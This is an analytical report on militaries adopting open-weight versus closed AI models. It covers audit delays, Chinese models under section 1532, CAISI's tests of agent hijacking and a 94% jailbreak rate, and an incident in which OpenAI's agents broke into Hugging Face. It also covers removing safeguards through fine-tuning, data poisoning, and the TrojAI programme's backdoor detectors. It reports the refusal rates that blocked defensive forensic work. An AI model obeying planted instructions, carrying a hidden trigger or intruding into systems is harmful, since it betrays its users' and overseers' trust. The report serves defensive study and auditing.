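Checking a model takes time, and developers release more advanced models in the meantime. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. TechRadar reported that the agreement covered "all lawful uses" and that the model would run on government cloud infrastructure. Staff got access on 31 August, the day Nextgov published *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

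That is a wait of at least six months. At 15 Epoch points a year, the frontier advances about 7.5 points in that time, which is nearly the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models. If the Pentagon had chosen a version in February and released the same one in August, the delay would have erased most of the advantage of buying a closed model. If OpenAI supplied a newer version near the end, staff lost less of that advantage, but the testers had less time to examine the model before approving it.

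Testing accounts for only part of the delay. According to Nextgov, the military version has additional security functions for handling sensitive unclassified information, and engineers had to build them. The two sides were also negotiating over classified work that winter. The episode is therefore only a rough measure of how long it takes to get a commercial model through the Pentagon's checks and into use. Getting one onto a classified network could well take longer.

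Open-weight models don't avoid this burden. An engineer can download one on the day of its release and start testing without waiting for a contract, but has to do much of the work that a supplier would otherwise do. Customising a model adds more work. FitzGerald and colleagues carried out over 40 full training runs. A unit that retrains its model every month on new reports would need to test it again each time.

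A military with its own copy of a model can keep running the old version during tests of the new one, which makes a slow, careful audit easier to tolerate.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is useful to an auditor. Suppose a model correctly identifies a vehicle in a satellite image, but its reasoning shows that it relied on the image's file name. A test that scored only the answer would miss this problem, and the model would fail on images with uninformative names.

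Suppliers of closed models often show customers only a summary of this text, but a military that runs the weights itself can record all of it. Even the full text does not prove how a model reached its answer, because the model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with the actual process.

A model might solve harder problems, or solve them faster, if its developers let it reason in a private shorthand or in numbers that it never turns into words. Rewarding it only for correct answers may also make its written reasoning harder to follow. Developers who want to keep that reasoning readable have to forgo some of these methods. It is hard to measure how much performance they lose, because they would have to train the same model both with and without the restriction.

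Removing the reasoning instead would make the model less accurate. In the EdgeRunner study, the original gpt-oss-20b made about 22% fewer errors on a set of very difficult science questions at the high reasoning setting than at medium, and about 16% more at low. These differences are uncertain by 8 to 10 percentage points, but the trend toward fewer errors with more reasoning is fairly clear. A unit that sets its model to low to get quicker answers loses accuracy and gives its auditors less reasoning to read.

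Fine-tuning can also damage a model's reasoning. FitzGerald and colleagues read their models' output and found that training on small batches of records disturbed the reasoning. Adding reasoning text written by a larger model to the training data made performance worse in every run. An audit of a tuned model should therefore check its answers and also compare its reasoning with the original model's.

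### What a military gains by holding the weights

A military that holds a model's weights can train it on secret data without showing that data to the supplier. EdgeRunner and the Army did something similar with Camo at a lower level of sensitivity, using facilities authorised for controlled unclassified information. An intelligence agency could do the same with Secret or Top Secret reports on its own network if it had the hardware and the engineers.

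Suppliers of closed models also offer to adapt them, but they do the work themselves. The Intercept (2026) obtained a contract document under which OpenAI was to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security problems, with "minimal refusal rates". A Justice Department lawyer later said the document was not the final version, and a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. Regardless of the final wording, the Pentagon has an interest in how often a model refuses its requests. It has to negotiate with the supplier to change this in a closed model, whereas its own engineers can retrain an open-weight one.

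Offline use may matter most in a war. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data centre or cut the connection to it, and that security rules often keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. OpenAI told Nextgov that ChatGPT is poorly suited to combat because it needs connectivity and a lot of computing power. A model with 20 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up about 10 gigabytes, so it fits on a good laptop, and a submarine could carry several such models.

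A unit that holds the weights can also keep using the same version. AISI counts this among the benefits of open-weight models, because a provider can't change or retire them. It also helps auditors, since test results from March still apply in October if the fingerprints of the weights and surrounding software are the same. But a unit that keeps one version for a year falls about 15 Epoch points further behind. Since the unit decides when to upgrade, it can at least weigh that loss against the cost of another audit.

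Price is a smaller advantage. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long cyber test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. A military running a model on its own secure servers would have to buy the machines and pay cleared staff to maintain them, so it might save much less, or nothing.

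### Does openness make a model more secure?

NVIDIA argues for "trust through transparency". Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model and find vulnerabilities, biases and unintended behaviour that one organisation might miss, and developers can then fix them. This argument has considerable merit because thousands of people may use a popular open-weight model in ways its developer never considered, and anyone who finds a flaw can demonstrate it on the same weights. Customers of a closed supplier mostly have to rely on the supplier's own staff and a few invited testers.

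The argument is weaker for a military version, because outsiders can study the public Nemotron but not a version that an agency has trained on classified reports. Cleared staff must find any new faults in that version on their own. Even for the public model, access to the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a backdoor in them. An American research programme called TrojAI set out to test whether such backdoors can be detected.

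Public weights also help an adversary prepare attacks. A foreign intelligence service that suspects the Army is using a version of gpt-oss can download the original and look for inputs that mislead it, for as long as it likes and without anyone noticing. Some of those inputs may also mislead the Army's version. With a closed model, the service would have to either steal the weights or send requests to the supplier, who could detect and block them. An agency can reduce this risk by keeping secret which model it uses, but it then loses some of the outside scrutiny that NVIDIA's argument depends on, because researchers won't know which model most needs checking.

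Much of the public debate concerns a different danger, that criminals and hostile states will use open-weight models in attacks. Since developers cannot recall a released model, AISI values the lag between closed and open models partly because it gives defenders a few months to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

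Supporters of open release reply that defenders need these abilities too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

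Open weights can help both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. A company with good engineers may gain more than its attackers do, but that may not be true of a hospital, or of a military unit that has to carry every software update onto an isolated network by hand.

This debate is much more relevant to whether developers should release such models than to whether the Pentagon should use one that is already public, because attackers can download Nemotron whether or not the Army does. However, the Pentagon's purchases could encourage companies to release more capable models.

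A military that adopts an open-weight model also gets less help from civilian safety reviews. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models, but apparently not of open-weight ones so far. CAISI has evaluated some open-weight models anyway. It judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though well below those of the best closed American models. A similar review would be a useful starting point for an audit of Nemotron or Beam.

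## Open-weight models from a rival state

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so a military that wants the most capable model it can run on its own machines has to consider one trained by companies in a rival state. Congress has ruled out some of these models for the Pentagon, but an American company under attack ran a Chinese model in July 2026. Two years earlier, researchers tied to the Chinese military had built on an American model.

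### What section 1532 bans

U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* bans AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer, from Pentagon systems and devices, and leaves decisions about other developers to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary had 30 days from the act's signing in December 2025 to order the banned AI removed. The ban extends to companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake. Contractors may not use such AI to carry out a Pentagon contract, though the section doesn't stop them from using it in unrelated civilian work.

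For other developers, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance against AI that he judged a risk to national security. This part covers companies on certain US government lists, companies based in a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), and companies under such a nation's unmitigated ownership, control or influence.

Without further guidance from the Secretary, the statute does not ban GLM (from the Beijing company Z.ai, also called Zhipu), Kimi (from Moonshot) or Qwen (from Alibaba). Some summaries merge its two parts and so describe a broader ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as prohibiting systems from the covered nations in general, and the law firm Freshfields reads it in much the same way.

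| Model on a Pentagon system | Position under section 1532 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own weights on an air-gapped laptop | Banned without a waiver |
| An American company's fine-tuned version of a DeepSeek model | Unclear |
| GLM, Kimi or Qwen | Banned only if the Secretary issues guidance that covers it |
| An American company's product built on Kimi | Not banned without guidance, and unclear even with it |

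The first row follows from the section's wording, which covers the department's "systems and devices" and makes no exception for machines without a network connection. The section therefore applies to an offline copy of R1 because DeepSeek developed the model, even if that copy never sends anything to China.

It is less clear whether the ban covers products built on banned weights, because the section does not mention fine-tuned or renamed versions. It does cover "successor" AI, but only if DeepSeek or a High Flyer company developed the successor. If an American start-up trained R1 further on army manuals, its lawyers could argue that the start-up developed the resulting model, and the Pentagon could reply that nearly everything in it is still DeepSeek's work. The Pentagon's argument seems stronger for a lightly tuned model than for one trained from scratch on DeepSeek's answers.

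Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) expects the word "successor" to raise complex questions and advises contractors to prepare to certify compliance, with possible liability under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. A contractor can't safely sign that certificate without knowing which base model is inside each product it uses, and product names are little help in identifying it. For example, Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026).

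The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for evaluation and testing, for counterterrorism and other operational military activities, and for "mission critical functions". The last two grounds could cover almost anything a commander badly needs. The Secretary must take whatever steps he considers necessary to reduce the risk, but the law does not list any. The testing exception is the most useful to an auditor because it lets the Pentagon study DeepSeek's models without using them in operations.

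The same act also tells the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security barred DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, wants a broader ban. His No Adversarial AI Act would bar every foreign adversary's models from federal systems, but Congress had not passed it by that October.

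### The government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out that CAISI's staff ran DeepSeek's weights on machines they chose. The results are therefore relevant to a military, which would also run the weights itself rather than use DeepSeek's app.

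Two of the tests concerned security. In the first, CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and exposed them to malicious instructions along the way. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. The second test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

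CAISI's summary gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, with DeepSeek's agents obeying planted instructions about 12 times as often as the American agents, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is. If the American agents obeyed 1% of the instructions, the rate for DeepSeek's would be about 12%. An American rate of 5% would put DeepSeek's at about 60%, but the American agents would then be unsafe too.

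CAISI also looked for political slant. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 questions, according to the Israeli news site iHLS. In late 2025, CAISI put an expanded set of questions to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. An auditor working only in English would have measured about a quarter of the effect that an analyst would encounter in Chinese.

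In the most recent of these evaluations, in April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability on nine benchmarks it had committed to beforehand, two of which include tasks that are not public. It first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out a faulty set-up. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 matched American models about two months old, but CAISI placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Developers everywhere choose benchmarks that favour their own models, so auditors should keep some tests private.

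CAISI's summary of the V4 evaluation includes no results on hijacking or political slant. The 2025 figures for DeepSeek may not hold for V4, and they are even weaker evidence about another company's model. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The US government has a stake in how American models compare with a rival's. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and outside researchers can repeat much of the work because the weights are public.

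### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events that the agents had left. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

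The team first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which looked much like an attacker's because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face did not name them. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

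The episode is good evidence that refusals can reduce a model's usefulness more than a gap in ability does. Suppose a closed model could solve 90% of a cyber unit's tasks but refuses a fifth of them, spread evenly across easy and hard ones. It solves 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. An open-weight model that solves 75% and refuses nothing is the better tool, although it would rank lower on a benchmark without tasks that the closed model refuses. Hugging Face apparently faced a refusal rate close to 100% on the work that mattered.

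A military could measure this disadvantage in advance. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) proposes that the government track refusal rates on approved defensive work, how long responders take to sort through a live incident, and how much sensitive tasks rely on foreign models. Ondrejka discloses a commercial interest as chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, but the measurements would be useful whichever company won the contracts.

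But the incident does not show that the model had to be Chinese. Hugging Face's account contains no comparison with an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss or Nemotron, and a military customer may be able to negotiate a closed model with fewer refusals. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". This is an argument for holding a model's weights, whichever country the model comes from. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, concluded that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

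The incident also provides little evidence that GLM-5.2 would be safe on a military network. Z.ai had released the model only about a month earlier, and Hugging Face doesn't report checking it for hidden behaviour or give an error rate for the analysis. Hugging Face's staff could check a doubtful conclusion against the log, but an intelligence analyst often has no record that complete to check a model's summary against. The intruders also had no known connection to the Chinese state. If they had been Chinese military hackers, Hugging Face would have had more reason to worry about what a Beijing company's model might leave out.

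An attack log is also risky for a model to read because the attacker wrote much of it. An intruder who expects an AI investigation can leave instructions in the log for the investigating model. CAISI measured the vulnerability of DeepSeek's models to this kind of attack, and a military planning to copy Hugging Face's approach should first do the same for GLM-5.2.

### ChatBIT and the Chinese military's later models

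Chinese military researchers have also built on an open-weight model from a rival state. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model developed by researchers from two Beijing universities and the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue that they had gathered online. They wanted the model to answer questions about military intelligence with fewer invented facts.

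Zhang and colleagues offered weak evidence for ChatBIT's performance. They compared it with only one other model, Vicuna-13B, and reported gains of 1.6 to 3.2 points on four standard scores, BLEU and three versions of ROUGE. These scores measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. "The brigade has crossed the river" and "the brigade has not crossed the river" overlap almost completely, so a higher score does not establish that ChatBIT was more reliable.

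Press reports made the model sound stronger. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4. The 90% figure describes the models ChatBIT beat, but the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open source Llama model* applies it to ChatBIT itself. Accounts of the base model also differ. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2, while the researchers' abstract calls it LLaMA-13B, the name of the earlier generation. Since accounts conflict even for a model its makers described in print, auditors should expect trouble identifying the base model of products whose makers disclose less.

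Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of words and word fragments used to train a large model. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT started from a model Meta had already trained and needed the records only to specialise. Even for that purpose, 100,000 was a small number, since EdgeRunner used 16 times as many records for its American military model.

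Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its terms, which at the time prohibited military and espionage uses. It had few ways to enforce those terms against someone who already had the weights, so the restriction mostly affected organisations that obey licences. Later that year Meta allowed American government agencies and defence contractors to use Llama, as RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) recounts.

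No public evidence shows that ChatBIT entered service. Pomfret and Pang found another paper in which researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker discussed using Llama 2 to train airborne jamming strategies, but that was also research.

Since then, the Chinese military has shown much more interest in Chinese models. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders in 2025 from organisations linked to the military that mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes plans to build DeepSeek into command and intelligence systems. It also describes a continuing debate in which some powerful institutions back the model and others doubt its usefulness. Reuters could not verify all the tenders the paper cites, according to its report in the Taipei Times (2025). In April 2026, CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting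 China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* independently reported military requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek.

The most specific records appeared in a November 2026 report by two House committees, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. A notice from October 2024 was for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, with local adaptation. In January 2026 the military sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and a notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, where it was to support "intelligent attack". The committees had "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. Tenders are good evidence of what an armed force wants but weaker evidence of what it has working,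 and the committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek.

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese defence researchers have also used leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train their own. Both companies sell closed models. Keeping the weights secret stops a rival from copying a model, but the rival can still train its own model on the answers.

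### What an air gap stops

People who object to Chinese models are often thinking of DeepSeek's app, which sends what users type to the company's servers. When a downloaded model runs on a properly isolated machine, neither the weights nor the software that runs them can send data out. An air gap therefore addresses the most familiar worry, but several others remain.

| Risk | What an air gap does about it | What else helps |
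|---|---|---|
| The system sends data to the developer | Stops it from leaving by network | Checks on removable media |
| The model file runs hostile code when opened | Limits the damage to the isolated network | Safe file formats; inspection before import |
| Slanted analysis | Nothing | Tests in every language that analysts use; a second model from another developer |
| Flawed code | Nothing while the code is being written | Human review and automated scanning |
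| Hidden instructions or triggers in documents | Stops stolen data from leaving by network, but not false answers | Narrow permissions; comparison with the original documents |

Slanted analysis can do harm unnoticed because each answer looks reasonable. Suppose a unit uses a Chinese model to summarise 200 Chinese-language statements about Taiwan, and the model softens a threat in 20 of them. If the cause is a political slant, the errors all lean the same way, and reading more summaries makes an analyst more confident in a mistaken view. Careless errors would exaggerate some threats and play down others, so an analyst who read all 200 summaries would still get a fair picture.

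Flawed code can stay in use after the model that wrote it is gone. A programmer on a classified network might ask a model for a tool that sorts supply requests, and the code could contain a weakness that an intruder finds years later. Colleagues may also copy the tool to a network that is not isolated. Neither CAISI's 2025 summary on DeepSeek nor its later ones on Kimi and V4 report how often the models write vulnerable code. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) lists this among the questions on which policymakers need evidence about both American and Chinese models.

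The documents brought into an isolated network may be its weakest point. As CAISI notes, instructions that hijack an agent can arrive in emails, websites and code. Analysts need such material, so an air-gapped intelligence system takes it in all day, by hand or through one-way links. It may include intercepted messages, captured papers and foreign news, much of it written by the rival state.

Hijacking works on any model that follows instructions too readily, so the attacker needs no help from the developer. A backdoor requires someone to have tampered with the model beforehand, but its trigger could be an innocent-looking phrase that no filter would stop. In both cases, the air gap would prevent a compromised model from emailing a password to Beijing, but the model could still leave a warning out of a summary or change a file that it has permission to edit. A unit that only wants summaries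 should therefore not let the model edit anything.

### An identical copy in the opponent's hands

An opponent that has the same weights as a military's model can practice attacks on its own copy. It could write a report about a troop movement in many different ways, run each version through the copy, and publish the one that the model most often misreads.

This danger also applies to American open-weight models, but the country of origin matters because a developer knows far more about its model than the public does. The developer has the training data, earlier versions and its own records of where the model fails. If the Pentagon ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese military could in principle ask Zhipu for all of that, while the Pentagon would have only the weights and whatever Zhipu chose to publish.

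Fine-tuning gives some protection, but many of the public model's weaknesses probably remain. An agency can measure this by collecting inputs that mislead the public model and testing them on its tuned version. If 80 of 100 still work, fine-tuning has added very little security.

Open weights are useful to both sides. If the Chinese military runs DeepSeek on its command systems, American analysts can download models from the same family and study how they misinterpret information. The testing exception in Section 1532 allows the Secretary to permit this. The analysts would not have the Chinese military's fine-tuned version, so their findings would only partly apply to it.

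### Taking the safeguards off

Anyone who has a model's weights can also train it to stop refusing requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on China, says that doing this to Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It considers this a serious danger because the model can build working cyberattacks. It also cites public reports that a hacker who breached several South Korean banks used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

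A military may want a model's refusals removed, because a unit that studies enemy malware or plans air strikes can't use a model that declines to discuss either. CAISI's two security results therefore differ in importance for a military buyer. A 94% success rate for jailbreaks is alarming in a public chatbot, but it matters less if every user is cleared and entitled to the answers. A model that obeys instructions hidden in a document is dangerous to a military whatever its policy on refusals, because those instructions come from someone other than the user.

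Removing a model's refusals creates new risks. Ondrejka points out that a self-hosted model with its safety training removed would be useful to a disloyal insider, so a military that removes the limits needs stricter logs of who uses the model and for what. Retraining may also weaken behavior the unit wanted to keep, such as ignoring instructions that arrive inside a document, so engineers would have to repeat the hijacking test on the altered model. They also couldn't assume that removing the refusals had removed a backdoor, which could survive training meant to change something else.

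### A ban by origin or a test for every model

The argument for a ban starts from the weakness of testing. The joint House report warns that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because any AI system can have hidden faults, and he thinks organisations should guard against them regardless of where a model was made. That is true, but a rival state has a motive to plant a fault and may be able to press a company on its territory into doing so. It is reasonable to give weight to that motive when testing can't settle whether a fault exists.

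A ban is also easy to apply and may save money later. The committees recall that American phone companies kept buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think AI models will be harder to remove because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to extend the restrictions beyond DeepSeek and keep Chinese models out of all government systems and federal contract work. A ban would also spare the Pentagon, which has struggled to fill its oversight posts, from having to test whole families of models.

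Sherman makes the best case on the other side. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors but argues that a general ban would have stopped Hugging Face from using the tool that worked. He wants policymakers to judge models by scenario and evidence, and to check whether American models are useful to network defenders. A model's origin is only a rough guide to its risk, since an American company could also train on poisoned public text without knowing it, as DeepSeek did.

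A ban can also make people careless about the models it allows. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, told the committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks model files against their fingerprints and allows only secure file formats. These precautions would also be useful for a unit running Nemotron. A fingerprint check would miss a backdoor, but limits on what the model may do would reduce the harm from one.

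For classified networks, the case for exclusion is stronger at present. None of CAISI's three summaries reports a planted backdoor in a Chinese model, but they don't describe a search for one, and no test could yet rule one out. Exclusion would mean a real loss of capability, perhaps a year or more for a unit that would otherwise have used the best open-weight model. That loss is easier to justify for a tool that reads intelligence every day than for a week-long forensic job on a sealed machine, with a log to check the answers against. A waiver for such forensic jobs would be sensible if someone had tested the model before the emergency. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a vetted model ready in advance.

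Even if the Pentagon excluded Chinese models, it would still have to test American ones. The exclusion also would not work without better records, because section 1532 does not say how to treat a DeepSeek model that an American company has retrained and sold under another name. Congress could solve much of this problem by requiring every supplier to name the base model in its product and by specifying how much retraining, if any, makes it a different model.

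## The TrojAI programme to detect planted backdoors

Bans on rival states' models would matter less if auditors could reliably find planted backdoors. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop tools for this. Work started in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes detectors that worked well on many small models but calls large language models an unsolved security problem.

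### How the programme tested its detectors

TrojAI assumed that an organisation has obtained a finished model from someone else and cannot see how the developer trained it. The auditor has the weights and must judge whether they contain a backdoor. A military that downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position.

Four teams, led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International, wrote the detectors with university partners. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with three other laboratories. The testers trained 19,264 models for the programme and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some for the teams to study and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its software, which NIST ran on machines with no network connection. This prevented the teams from examining the secret models by hand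 or adjusting their software partway through a test.

The first models, in 2020, were image classifiers that identified signs in street scenes. A small coloured shape could make a backdoored model misread the sign it was on. The programme moved on to text in 2021 and to object detection in 2022. One backdoored object detector found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a particular patch on its side. Large language models came last, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

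The totals for each type of model, added up from the individual rounds of testing, are very uneven:

| Type of model | Number in the programme |
|---|---|
| Smaller text models, such as those that judge sentiment | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 |
| Agents that learn by trial and error, mostly in simple games | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 918 |
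| Large language models | 194 |

Therefore, only 1% of the models were of the kind the Pentagon is now putting on its classified networks. The largest had 9 billion weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 13 times as many.

TrojAI mostly left out the other obvious approach, searching the training data for poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. A reviewer who reads only a sample of a large dataset will therefore probably see none of them. For example, someone who reads 10,000 random documents from a set of 100 million has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the 250.

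### Statistical analysis of the weights

The teams settled on two main ways to examine a finished model. One is weight analysis, which searches for statistical oddities in the model's weights. A backdoor has to override the rest of the input, and training a model to do this can leave some of its weights unusually large. Suppose an image classifier has ten possible answers, and the weights feeding nine of them add up to between 18 and 22 each. If the weights feeding the tenth add up to 35, an auditor should look at that answer first.

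Most of the detectors used many such measurements at once:

1. The auditor collects models already known to be clean or backdoored, preferably with the same design and task as the suspect model.
2. A program summarises the weights in each layer of each model. It records, for instance, their average, their spread and their highest and lowest values, along with measures of how the layer combines its inputs.
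3. The auditor trains a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones using these summaries.
4. The program summarises the suspect model in the same way, and the classifier estimates the probability that it has a backdoor.

This is usually quick because the auditor never has to run the suspect model. ICSI's software took about ten minutes to evaluate all the models in one round of malware detectors. It took about 34 hours on a round of object detectors, where it had to calculate many more measurements.

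The reference models are harder to obtain. An auditor checking a new language model with 100 billion weights can't easily get a hundred similar models, half of them with known backdoors, because training them would cost far more than scanning the suspect model.

Weight analysis is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the auditor can subtract the original weights and study only the difference. This could help an army check a contractor's version of gpt-oss. It wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already in gpt-oss, since the subtraction would remove it.

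### Searching for the trigger

The other method, trigger inversion, tries to reconstruct an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. For an image classifier that identifies military vehicles, the search might go as follows:

1. The auditor takes some ordinary pictures of tanks and picks a wrong answer, such as "truck".
2. A program adds the same faint pattern to every picture. It then uses the model's weights to calculate how changing each part of the pattern would affect the model's confidence in "truck".
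3. The program adjusts the pattern slightly in the most effective direction and repeats this many times, keeping the pattern as small as it can.
4. The auditor repeats the search for other pairs of right and wrong answers. A pattern that is much smaller than the others, and still works on nearly every picture, may be a planted trigger.

The number of searches grows quickly with the number of possible answers. A classifier with 20 possible answers has 380 (20 × 19) pairs of right and wrong answers. K-Arm, one of the Purdue University group's programs, cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with earlier tools by concentrating on the pairs that looked promising. Object detectors are harder still to scan, because one picture can contain many objects. Existing tools took about 50 hours on average to scan a detector, but the programme allowed ten minutes. The same group cut the time to a few hundred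 seconds.

Text needs a different search, because a program can make a pixel slightly redder but can't make "river" slightly more like "bridge". Some detectors therefore start with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary and gradually adjust the weights until one word dominates.

For large language models, the Purdue group's BAIT program looks for the hidden response rather than the trigger. It tries each word or word fragment in the vocabulary as the start of a possible response and checks whether the model assigns suspiciously high probability to the words that follow. This works because training a model to produce a fixed response makes each word of that response a strong cue for the next.

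The two methods ask different things of an auditor:

| | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The weights; no need to run the model | Usually the weights, and a way to run the model on ordinary inputs |
| Reference models | Many clean and backdoored ones | Few or none for the search itself, though some help in deciding what counts as suspicious |
| Computing time | Usually short once the classifier exists | From minutes to days for each model |
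| Result | A probability | A possible trigger or hidden response that others can test |

The last row may be the most important for an audit. A supplier can endlessly dispute a statistical classifier's score of 0.8, but would find it much harder to dispute a pattern that makes the model mistake tanks for trucks whenever anyone adds it to a picture.

### Results by type of model

Reese and colleagues report most results as the area under a curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0.

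The table gives the best AUC that they list for each method in their main comparisons.

| Type of model and date of the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | Not listed | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
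| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Text question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | Not listed |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic monitors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Not listed | 1.00 |

Most of these scores are good, and two very different methods often did equally well, which is encouraging. The network monitors are the clearest failure. An AUC of about 0.7 means that a detector rates a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one nearly three times in ten.

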